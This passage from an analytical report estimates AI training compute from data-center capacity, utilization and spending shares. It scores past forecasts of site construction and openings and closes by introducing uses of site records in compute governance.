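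If utilization could be anywhere from 5 to 35%, it would contribute almost 40% of the combined uncertainty, and the share of the site used for training would contribute just over half. A range this wide is plausible for recent models because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

Utilization also depends on the number format. Epoch AI measures sites by their 8-bit speed because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. Chips typically run half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so a 16-bit run at Abilene would use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Applying a utilization figure from a 16-bit run to the 8-bit peak will probably overestimate training compute, because memory and networking don't become twice as fast when the arithmetic does.

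The range for duration is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and projects that they could last a full year by around 2029. A year-long run at Abilene would use 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but runs much longer than a year are unlikely, according to the same analysis. A company that waits that long can release a model trained with outdated methods and chips.

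### How much compute goes to training

The 6.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP is close to the most that Abilene could supply in 100 days. It would be a poor forecast of the training compute for OpenAI's next model, because AI companies also need their chips to answer users' questions and run experiments.

The best-known breakdown of an AI company's compute spending is OpenAI's for 2024. Reports based on documents shown to investors put it at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference, which means running finished models for users. The reports also gave $1 billion for research compute, but that figure spread the cost over several years, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI incurred about $2 billion in 2024. Using that estimate, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D), including training, and about $6.8 billion on compute in total.

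Denain and Wu report that only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending went to the final training runs of models it released. That is about $480 million, or 7% of all its compute spending. Most of this was probably for GPT-4.5, whose final run cost about $390 million if we take the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size, duration and price. The rest of the R&D spending went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

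Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final training runs accounted for 12.3% of that spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share is less certain because one video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the company's estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%.

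A company behind the frontier might spend a larger share of its compute on final runs, because it can copy what worked for others instead of experimenting. MiniMax fits this theory but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it. The percentages measure spending. Experiments often leave chips idle between jobs, so the final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher.

No equally detailed breakdown exists for later years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after R&D had taken a larger share in 2024. If final runs still made up a tenth of R&D compute, they used only about 5% of OpenAI's total in 2025. Inference may have taken a larger share since then. In a finding from May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for models' output seemed to be growing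 much faster than the capacity to supply it.

These percentages allow a rough forecast. Abilene could perform 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at 35% utilization. If OpenAI used the campus the way it used its compute overall in 2024, 7% of that, or 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would go to the final training runs of all its released models. At 5%, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But OpenAI could reserve Abilene for training and serve its users from other data centers, in which case the share going to final runs would be many times the company average.

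A company can also train a larger model without new chips by giving training a larger share of its existing compute. Epoch AI argues that labs may be able to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two this way, even if long lead times slow the growth of their total compute. An analyst who tracks only construction sites would not anticipate this increase.

#### Chips outside the frontier labs

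Many AI data centers aren't used by frontier developers. Epoch AI's central estimates of compute use in December 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, or 6.1 million in total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating worldwide, so the five labs used a little under 40%.

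Google and Meta sites especially may use much of their compute for work other than training their owners' frontier models. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use its Gemini models. Meta uses large AI models to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and Epoch AI reports that outside estimates from mid-2025 put this work at about half of Meta's AI compute. A new Meta data center could therefore add a lot of AI capacity but contribute little to the company's next frontier model.

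### When the tenant changes

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis to train its own Grok models. Work to convert a former Electrolux factory began in April 2024, and 100,000 H100s were running by early September, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. By the time of its latest estimate, the site had 276,000 H100e and 340 MW of IT power.

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which was built to train xAI's models but would now serve Anthropic's users. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Anthropic had been limiting customers' use of Claude because it couldn't keep up with demand, and that it raised some of those limits when it announced the deal. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes Anthropic's statement that the new capacity would directly benefit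 Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers.

Running for 100 days at 35% utilization, Colossus 1 could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A forecast from early 2026 could reasonably have counted that compute toward xAI's next model. The deal then moved the capacity from xAI to Anthropic, with little effect on the world's total. xAI lost access to the equivalent of about 45% of the capacity it had used at the end of 2025, while Anthropic gained almost a quarter of its own total.

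Satellite images would not have revealed any of this. Epoch AI saw no major changes at the site between February and mid-June, apart from new solar panels nearby. It dates Anthropic's use from about June 1 only because the announcement promised access by the end of May.

Epoch AI's table of record-setting sites lists each site's current user even in rows for earlier years, so it shows Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, when xAI was using it. An analyst who used that table to match old training runs to sites would wrongly attribute xAI's computers to Anthropic.

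### Idle data centers in China

A finished site can do little AI training. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that many new AI data centers in China were largely unused, and cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was idle. Local governments and investors, some with little experience in AI, had rushed to build after ChatGPT's success. Many chose remote provinces with cheap electricity, which are suitable for training because it doesn't require immediate responses to users.

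Fewer Chinese companies then wanted to train large models of their own, partly because DeepSeek had released strong ones that anyone could use. Demand shifted toward serving users, who get faster answers from data centers near big cities. Some owners may also have cared more about cheap land, loans and subsidized power than about the computing business.

If 80% of a site's chips are idle, its actual compute is at most a fifth of what the power formula gives, even if the estimates of its power and chips are perfect. It's unclear how well the 80% figure describes any particular site, and it may mix empty racks with unrented chips. It also dates from early 2025, so it can't be applied directly to Chinese sites today.

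Idle sites can also distort comparisons between countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 15% of the computing performance in its dataset to China and 75% to the United States. These shares are based on the chips' theoretical peak speed, so an idle supercomputer counts as much as a busy one. If a larger share of Chinese than American chips were idle, the American lead in computing actually done would have been wider than these percentages suggest.

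American hyperscalers and frontier labs are less likely to leave finished sites idle while they are short of compute. The Chinese case is a better warning about speculative developers, who may finish a building before they have a customer for it.

### Runs that don't match sites

The conversion treats a site as one computer, but Epoch AI notes that the buildings at a site may not be networked together. Chips training a model together must exchange results constantly. If the chips at Abilene couldn't exchange results between buildings fast enough, the largest run there would have to fit into one building, with about 127,000 H100e. In 100 days, that run would use at most 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth of the figure for the whole campus.

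Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100 equivalents could also carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. A gigawatt campus may therefore produce many small experimental models without producing a record-breaking one.

A single site's capacity underestimates the largest possible run when one run uses several sites. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, and Google did the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI also uses Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which has about 769,000 H100e. If it could combine all of that capacity with Abilene's, the ceiling for a 100-day run would rise from 6.1 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But Microsoft uses part of the Atlanta site itself, and nobody outside the companies knows how much.

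Multi-site runs could become more common if training runs keep growing on trend. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. The largest site today has 1.475 million. Epoch AI's list of sites expected to become the largest includes a Google site called Goodnight, with 2.0 million in October 2027, and a site in Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million the following month. The list doesn't name a user for the Cedar Rapids site, so analysts can't yet assign its capacity to any developer.

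If a company can train across sites, its total computing capacity is a safer upper limit on training compute than the capacity of its largest campus. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 could have performed about 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. That limit is very loose, because reaching it would have required shutting down ChatGPT.

### Site records and the largest training runs

If site capacity is a useful leading indicator of training compute, the two should have grown together, and until early 2025 they roughly did. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019, while that of company-owned ones grew 2.7-fold. The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Longer runs explain much of the difference. With runs getting 1.4 times longer each year, the compute per run on company-owned machines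 would have grown about 3.8-fold a year.

Epoch AI calculated how much compute each frontier model would have used if its hardware had run for one year. This measure grew 3.2-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.3). The record for single-site capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. The two rates are close, although they cover different periods.

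Some of that agreement comes from how analysts make the estimates. When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, analysts often calculate it from the size of the cluster and the length of the run. If they infer the cluster size from the site, the training compute will appear to follow the site's capacity. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated the cluster size partly from satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona.

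The table compares the record site with the largest run with a public estimate at each date. The ceilings assume 100 days at 35% utilization. The site figures through May 2026 are from Epoch AI's list of records, and the last figure is its current estimate for Colossus 2.

| Date | Record site | H100e | 100-day ceiling | Largest run with an estimate | Run as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
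| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 8% |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | Grok 3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 38% |
| July 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 28% |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 18% |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 11% |
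| December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 8.8 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 6% |

Grok 3 is the best case for the method. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s for most of the time xAI was training it, so the ceiling on its training compute was about 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ is 77% of that, and the lower estimate of 3.5 × 10²⁶ is 58%. Someone who had counted the chips in September 2024 could have predicted Grok 3's training compute to within a factor of two.

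Since then, the size of the largest site has grown more than sevenfold, while the compute used in the largest known training run has hardly grown. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than half of what Colossus 2 could perform in 100 days.

One reason for the gap is how companies chose to use their compute. OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled in 2025, but Epoch AI found that the company trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the big companies instead put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas explained that a lab wants to get its algorithms right before it commits to a long and expensive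 run. Grok 4 may show why, because xAI pre-trained it on more data than any other model at the time, yet it wasn't judged much better than smaller models.

The other reason is that larger runs have probably taken place without anyone publishing an estimate. ずんこ。 (2026) reported on a Japanese gaming site that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips (*AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた*). According to *Oracle完成OpenAI合作所需租金筹集，Abilene园区已投入GPT-6训练*, a machine-written news brief from DoNews, Oracle said on November 20 that the training used the Abilene campus.

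If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Blackwell chips for 100 days at 35% utilization, the run took about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4. That would be a quarter of the chips at the finished campus, or half of those in the four buildings that were probably operating at the time. But the duration, the utilization and the mix of chips are all guesses. If reinforcement learning made up most of the run, the true FLOP count could easily be several times lower.

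#### How uncertain the run estimates are

Two Epoch AI sources imply different amounts of training compute for GPT-4.5. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵. Its analysis of OpenAI's spending assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, which would be 1.1 to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% of their 16-bit peak. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, utilization would have to be about 21% to match the list's figure. The GPT-4.5 estimate could be off by a factor of five or more, even though OpenAI's chips and spending in 2024 are unusually well documented.

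When a developer discloses almost nothing, analysts can estimate training compute from a model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 times the true value. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which get better scores by using more compute on each answer. Epoch AI therefore lists o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP but gives no specific estimate for either.

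Epoch AI labels the estimates in its model database by how uncertain they are. "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. The record for single-site capacity has grown about 18-fold since August 2024, so a speculative estimate could be off by a larger factor than the growth it is supposed to help explain.

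Analysts now know the size of the largest sites much better than the size of the largest training runs. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, which is also when the two records in the table began to diverge. The table therefore can't show whether training has really fallen behind construction. A few developers could resolve this question by publishing how many chips they trained on, for how long and at what utilization.

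## How past forecasts built on these signals turned out

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* tests how reliable published opening dates are. It uses a list from September 8, 2025 of 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, that the industry data firm IIR Energy expected to open by the end of June 2026.

About 5.5 GW of the listed capacity opened on time, so the listed dates were wrong for about half of it. Projects added to the database only after September contributed another 5.3 GW. The total that opened was about 10 GW, although these rounded figures sum to 10.8 GW. A forecast of 11 GW was therefore only 2% too high against the larger total, or 10% against the smaller.

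The forecast total was nearly right because two large errors canceled. Delays removed 5.5 GW from the total, and projects missing from the list added almost as much. An analyst who correctly guessed that half of the listed capacity would be late, and halved the total to account for it, would have predicted 5.5 GW and missed nearly half of what opened.

The two errors won't always be the same size. A large data center usually takes more than a year to build, so builders had probably started most of the 5.3 GW by September, but the database didn't include it. A complete list would have shown about 16 GW, 50% more than what opened.

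### Dates that were too early to be true

SynMax estimates an earliest, median and latest opening date for each project, based on how far construction has progressed and how long other projects took to open from the same stage. It compared these estimates with the dates IIR Energy had reported.

| Reported opening date | Projects | Capacity | Share of capacity that missed the date | Average shift |
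|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 99% | 282 days |
| Between its earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% | 106 days |
| Before its median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 69% | 192 days |

Of the 12 projects whose reported dates were earlier than SynMax thought possible, only one, a 30 MW facility, opened on schedule. An analyst can apply the same check to any site with a recent image. If a developer promises a building in six months and nobody has ever finished one from that stage in less than nine months, the developer will almost certainly miss that date.

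The other two rows are harder to interpret. The first two groups should add up to the third, but they contain only 51 of its 100 projects. SynMax labels every group "within 90 days" without explaining the phrase, and some tolerance around the dates may account for the difference. It also says that accuracy at the median is near 50%, but its table gives 69%. The higher figure makes sense for dates before the median, since projects should miss such dates more than half the time.

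The table also implies that developers whose reported dates were later than SynMax's median met them for roughly nine tenths of that capacity. Of the 5.5 GW on the list that was late, 5.2 GW had reported dates before SynMax's median, so only about 0.3 GW of the remaining 3.5 GW was late.

SynMax ran this test on its own product, using one list and one deadline. It doesn't report how often projects opened close to its median date, the figure a customer would most want. The results show that SynMax can recognize an unrealistic date, but they are much weaker evidence that it can predict the real one.

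Other firms have found that developers meet their dates more often. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) reports that about 72% of data centers due within the next four quarters have historically opened on time. Goldman Sachs expects more delays from now on, with about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year arriving on time and 50% over the next two years. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), from the energy data company Sightline Climate, reports that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 slipped and that developers quietly moved the dates of another 10% of projects.

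These rates aren't directly comparable because Goldman Sachs' 72% is a share of data centers, SynMax's 50% is a share of capacity, and the firms used different lists. For a date within the next year, one half to three quarters is a reasonable starting estimate before looking at any images.

### Epoch AI's five gigawatt sites

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. This was a fairly easy test, because all five were already under construction and the forecast dates were only two to eight months away.

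Epoch AI's current listing gives IT power. The table converts it to facility power with Epoch AI's default ratios, except at Abilene, where it uses Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building. The crossing dates are estimates based on Epoch AI's June 2026 series of computing capacity at each site, converted to power with the site's latest ratio of power to computing capacity.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Estimated date reached | Latest facility power | Main reason for the miss |
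|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | By late March 2026 | About 1,240 MW | Probably late construction |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | About July 2026 | About 1,500 to 1,740 MW | Late construction |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | Not reached | About 760 MW | Mostly revised measurement |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached | About 810 MW | Revised measurement, possibly some delay |
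| Abilene | July 2026 | About November 1, 2026 | About 1,180 MW | Late construction |

None of the sites reached a gigawatt in the forecast month. Three had done so by December, about two, five and four months late. The power of the largest site doubles every ten months, so a four-month delay is equivalent to overestimating power by about a third. That is close to Epoch AI's stated margin of error for a site's power, which is usually a factor of 1.4.

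Abilene is the clearest case of late construction. In April, Epoch AI pushed back its dates for the last two buildings but did not change their expected size, and the site could not pass 1 GW without at least one of them. At Colossus 2, capacity in early April was still about half of what Epoch AI expected it to reach by July.

The database now lists the Fayetteville, Georgia, site as Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. Epoch AI called it a borderline case from the start. Its capacity doubled around mid-June, but Epoch AI lists only 636 MW of IT power, which would be less than 900 MW of facility power even at the higher default ratio. The June series shows no later expansion, so the site may never reach a gigawatt. Most of the forecast error was therefore in the site's size.

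The error in the Prometheus forecast is hard to judge because, when Epoch AI made the forecast, the site's total still included the misidentified production buildings and the 129,000 H100s credited to them. That many H100s would need roughly 180 MW of IT power. Adding this to the current 676 MW gives just over 1 GW of facility power, and adding it to the June series' estimate for late May gives almost the same result. If those buildings are counted, as they were at the time, the forecast may have been right to the month.

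Later revisions make Prometheus even harder to score. Epoch AI's June series put it at 760,000 H100e in late May. It was outside the top five in Epoch AI's November listing, and so below 637,000. In December it was back at 770,000. Meta is unlikely to have removed and then reinstalled more than 120,000 H100e of chips, so at least some of the movement must come from changed estimates.

Such revisions are routine. In November, for example, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus from 184 to 170 MW, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Scoring a forecast therefore requires a record of the original estimate and the definition behind it, because otherwise a corrected measurement can look like a construction delay or hide a real one.

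Epoch AI also made a longer forecast for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. It expected the first phase, which was almost ready, in March 2026, and the June series shows that phase running by mid-April, about a month late. It expected the whole site, then nearly two years away, to be operational by September 2027. It now expects that in the second quarter of 2028, already at least seven months later than first forecast.

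### Site records against a trend line

Collecting permits and satellite images is only worth the effort if it forecasts better than a simpler method. The simplest is to start from the last known record and assume the past growth rate continues.

In February 2025 the largest site had about 200,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). At the growth rate Pilz and colleagues found, a doubling every nine months, the largest site would have 0.96 million H100e in early November 2026 and 1.03 million in early December. Epoch AI used construction at Colossus 2 to forecast 1.4 million in 2026.

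The trend was more accurate in early November, but the site forecast was more accurate by early December. Epoch AI's November estimate for Colossus 2 was 1.112 million H100e, which made the trend 13% too low and the site forecast 26% too high. By early December the estimate had risen to 1.475 million, which made the trend 30% too low and the site forecast 5% too low.

The December estimate may itself be wrong. It shows IT power rising by 300 MW in about a month, which could reflect new equipment, a planned opening date that had passed or a new method of estimating. In August, Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1,531 MW eventually, after adding about 540 MW of cooling capacity to roughly 850 MW. SpaceXAI would have needed to install much of that added cooling in the fall, or bring in mobile coolers, to run 1,246 MW of computers in December.

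This comparison covers one site at two dates a month apart, so it would prove little even if the measurements were perfect. The choice of trend matters as much as the choice between methods. The newer doubling time of seven months would have given about 1.7 million in December, which is too high, but Epoch AI calculated it partly from data that nobody had in early 2025. Epoch AI also produced both the site forecast and the estimates used to score it. A fair test would need dozens of sites, dates fixed in advance and someone else to measure the results.

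Epoch AI's site forecast correctly named Colossus 2 as the site that would hold the record in 2026, which also identified the owner. A trend line gives only a number, so it can't show whether the next record will belong to SpaceXAI, Amazon or Meta.

### Two forecasts from further back

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended trends much further, projecting that the largest training cluster would grow about tenfold every two years. He put it at roughly 100,000 H100e and 100 MW in 2024, a million H100e and 1 GW in 2026, and 10 million H100e and 10 GW in 2028.

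The first two steps Aschenbrenner projected were accurate. Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100s and about 139 MW in September 2024, was close to the first, and Colossus 2 now slightly exceeds the second. He made the 2026 projection two years ahead, before work at Colossus 2 had begun, so he could not have used permits or satellite images of that site.

His figure of 10 GW for 2028 looks much too high for a single site. Epoch AI currently expects the largest site that year to be Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW, while the June series listed Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million H100e at the start of the year. A company could get closer to 10 GW by training across several campuses, and someone could still build a large site that hasn't started yet. But the fastest builders have needed about a year to reach the first gigawatt, so if a 10 GW site is coming in 2028, it should be visible soon. The site records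 therefore suggest that a trend that has held so far may be about to fail.

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) projected that global AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That implies about 18 million in December 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that 16 million were operating then. The forecast was about 15% too high after nine months, well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

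For December 2026, the same growth rate implies about 41 million H100e. Epoch AI's coverage estimate suggests about 34 GW of IT power worldwide. At the ratios of compute to IT power at New Carlisle and Colossus 2, that would support 27 to 40 million H100e, but the range for world IT power is so wide that the true total could easily be above or below 41 million. These data show little more than that the forecast has not clearly failed.

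### How schedules slipped in New Jersey and Texas

The averages conceal how a delay actually develops. Two sites that SemiAnalysis followed had contracts, money and buildings, yet both opened late.

Nebius, a neocloud, announced a 300 MW campus in New Jersey in March 2025. Its developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States but planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, using precast and prefabricated parts. The targets were 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year.

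According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the shell went up very quickly, but deliveries were late and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer. In September an executive said the developer was about to deliver the full 50 MW building. Satellite images that month showed chillers for only 25 MW going onto the roof, and in mid-December workers were still installing the second batch. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 25 MW arrived around October and the full 50 MW in January or February 2026. At the end of 2025 the site had about a quarter of the promised 100 MW.

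Ten or eleven months is still fast for a 50 MW data center. An analyst could have seen in March that the original schedule was unrealistic by comparing it with normal building times.

Core Scientific was preparing buildings for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas. In late 2024 it planned to begin delivering capacity at its CoreWeave sites by mid-2025, and it later promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. Permits, a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 systems, weather and construction problems caused delays. An image from October 29, 2025, two months before the deadline, showed several buildings without chillers.

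Epoch AI's June series supports this account. Denton had about 8,000 H100e at the end of May 2025, 40,000 at the end of the year and 130,000 by late February 2026. Core Scientific could fairly claim that delivery had begun by mid-2025, though the first installment was very small.

SemiAnalysis says it warned clients about the delay at Denton before CoreWeave reported it to investors, a good example of what images can add to a company's guidance. But SemiAnalysis chose which successes to describe and doesn't publish a full list of its warnings, so outsiders can't tell how many were false alarms.

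### Was half of the 2026 capacity delayed?

In February 2026, Wang and Sightline Climate published a widely repeated estimate that 30 to 50% of the data center capacity due to open in 2026 was unlikely to open by the end of the year. They tracked 777 projects larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 of these, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction. Another 11 GW had been announced but showed no visible progress, and they expected delays because construction usually takes 12 to 18 months.

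The 16 GW figure was worldwide (Utility Dive, *Sightline Climate launches PowerStack newsletter*, 2026). On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's data to report American figures of about 12 GW due and 5 GW under construction. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, other outlets then turned this into a claim that half of American data centers had been canceled or delayed.

Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline had counted only nine canceled projects and that delays were most common among smaller and newer developers. Wang told Axios, in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), that additions had hit a record in 2025 and that 2026 was on track to surpass it. If half of the 16 GW arrived late, the other 8 GW would still exceed the nearly 6 GW that Sightline counted for 2025.

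*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) also repeated the estimate in late July, when its data was months old. It reported the same 777 projects, with 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction, but attributed the figures to a firm called Currence. A project with no visible construction in February could have had a roof by then.

#### SemiAnalysis's reply

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that the claim used the wrong denominator. They said Sightline had taken developers' announcements at face value and so counted speculative projects that SemiAnalysis had never expected before 2028. They also said that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction.

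Independent counts suggest that Sightline missed a lot. Its worldwide figure for 2025 is below Goldman Sachs' 8.5 GW for the United States alone. Data Center Frontier's *Hyperscale and AI Demand Push North American Data Centers Toward Industrial Scale* reports that the property company JLL counted 9 GW of new capacity in North America in 2025 and 35 GW under construction at year-end. If a third of that 35 GW opened in 2026, it would be more than twice Sightline's 5 GW.

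Figures for capacity under construction are hard to compare because they cover different projects. Sightline's 5 GW covers only projects due in 2026, while the two hyperscalers' total may include buildings due later. JLL counted 66 GW under construction in North America by mid-2026, including 28 GW that companies were building for themselves (Steele, *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, 2026). CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) gives only 7,481 MW for the first half of the year. CBRE's survey concentrates on established markets, and JLL reports that 77% of the capacity under construction is outside them.

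SemiAnalysis's evidence for its own accuracy is weaker than it sounds. It says its forecast of what North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months, and its forecast for rented capacity by less than 5%. Those forecasts were stable, but they could still be wrong. It also says it "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but it made this claim in June, when the prediction could only be compared with CoreWeave's own guidance.

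Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) describes a separate warning, a Financial Times report in which SynMax's data put several large American projects more than three months behind schedule. One was the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, which the report listed at 1.4 GW with delivery in the second half of 2026. In early April, only one of its ten planned buildings showed signs of construction. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, but more realistically in 2027. Oracle and OpenAI said the work was on schedule.

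The two sides may have been describing different milestones. Vantage had promised only the first building in late 2026, not the whole campus. Epoch AI's June series dates the first capacity there to January 2027, which would make that building slightly late. An analyst who had listed all 1.4 GW under 2026 would have recorded a large delay, mostly from misreading the schedule.

#### How the year is ending

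No full count of 2026 openings exists yet, and the forecasts for the year used very different lists of projects. The SynMax row shows SynMax's April estimate of which projects were likely to open.

| Forecaster | Month in 2026 | Capacity listed for 2026 | Capacity expected to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | February | At least 16 GW worldwide | About 8 to 11 GW |
| SynMax | April | Over 30 GW | About 10 GW |
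| Goldman Sachs | May | 13.6 GW in the United States | About 13.7 GW |

Goldman Sachs' row looks odd because the bank expected only about 60% of scheduled capacity to arrive on time. It counted 2.2 GW in the first quarter and forecast 11.5 GW for the other three, a figure it described as adjusted. Together these roughly equal the 13.6 GW it called "scheduled", so that total may already include the adjustment.

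The evidence so far suggests that 2026 will be a record year. SynMax counted about 10 GW of openings in less than ten months to the end of June, a rate of about 12 GW a year, although Goldman Sachs' figures show a much slower first quarter. In Epoch AI's data, Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta together gained about 2.4 GW of IT power, or more than 3 GW of facility power, between the end of 2025 and early December 2026.

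Sightline was probably close to right about the share of announced projects that would miss their dates. SynMax's test, which covered an overlapping period, found that half of the listed capacity was late. SemiAnalysis was right that this didn't mean half as much capacity would open. The headline about canceled data centers was wrong because it used a list of announcements as a forecast of total capacity and counted late projects as canceled.

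A clearer test will come in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner, who had seen an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 GW, thought only about 25 GW would get built. That is about half of what Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues now expect. They called his number a "hunch," but their forecast can be judged against it. The gap is wide enough that differences in definition shouldn't determine which forecast is closer.

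### Signals ranked by lead time and reliability

The table lists the signals roughly from earliest to latest, with the two chip records last because they don't identify sites. The ratings are judgments based on the cases so far, since only a few signals have a measured success rate. Some signals have separate ratings for size and timing.

| Signal | Typical lead before operation | Evidence from past cases | Reliability |
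|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a grid connection | Four years or more | In Ohio, 19% of the load that customers asked about became contracts | Very low |
| Signed electric service agreement | Several years | Minimum bills make leaving expensive, but ramps can take four years | High for eventual size, low for the opening year |
| Land purchase and zoning | Two years or more | Developers often hold land without a tenant or power | Low |
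| First earthworks and structures | One to three years | SynMax could rule out 99% of the capacity with impossibly early dates | High for rejecting a date, medium for choosing one |
| Signed lease | Months to about three years | Tenants can rarely leave, but Denton opened late | High for commitment, medium for timing |
| Air permit application | Roughly one to two years | Project Jupiter replaced its planned power plant; xAI ran turbines before it had permits | Medium for size, low for timing |
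| Developer's date within the next year | Up to one year | One half to three quarters arrived on time | Medium |
| Finished roof | Five to eight months | Abilene's last two buildings had roofs in March 2026 and opened around November | Medium to high |
| Cooling equipment in place | Up to about two months | Missing chillers revealed the delays in New Jersey and Denton | High |
| Nvidia's order book | Up to five quarters | Two-year revenue should end about 4% above the announced figure | High for revenue, none for location |
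| Chip sales | About one quarter | Epoch AI's count of Blackwell chips was about 15% below Nvidia's | High for total computing capacity, none for location |

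## Use in compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centers it depends on. Large training runs need a lot of expensive hardware, which governments may find easier to track than software. Officials could use site records in three ways.

| Use | Most useful signals | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of who will have how much compute | Leases, signed power contracts, satellite images, chip sales | Capacity within a factor of about two, and the right tenant |
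| Checking what a company reports | Permits, images and utility statements about the same site | Depends on the claim, sometimes an exact count |
| Verifying an international agreement | Chip tracking, inspections and electricity data, with public records as leads | Very few missed sites, even small ones, and few false accusations |

### Early warning

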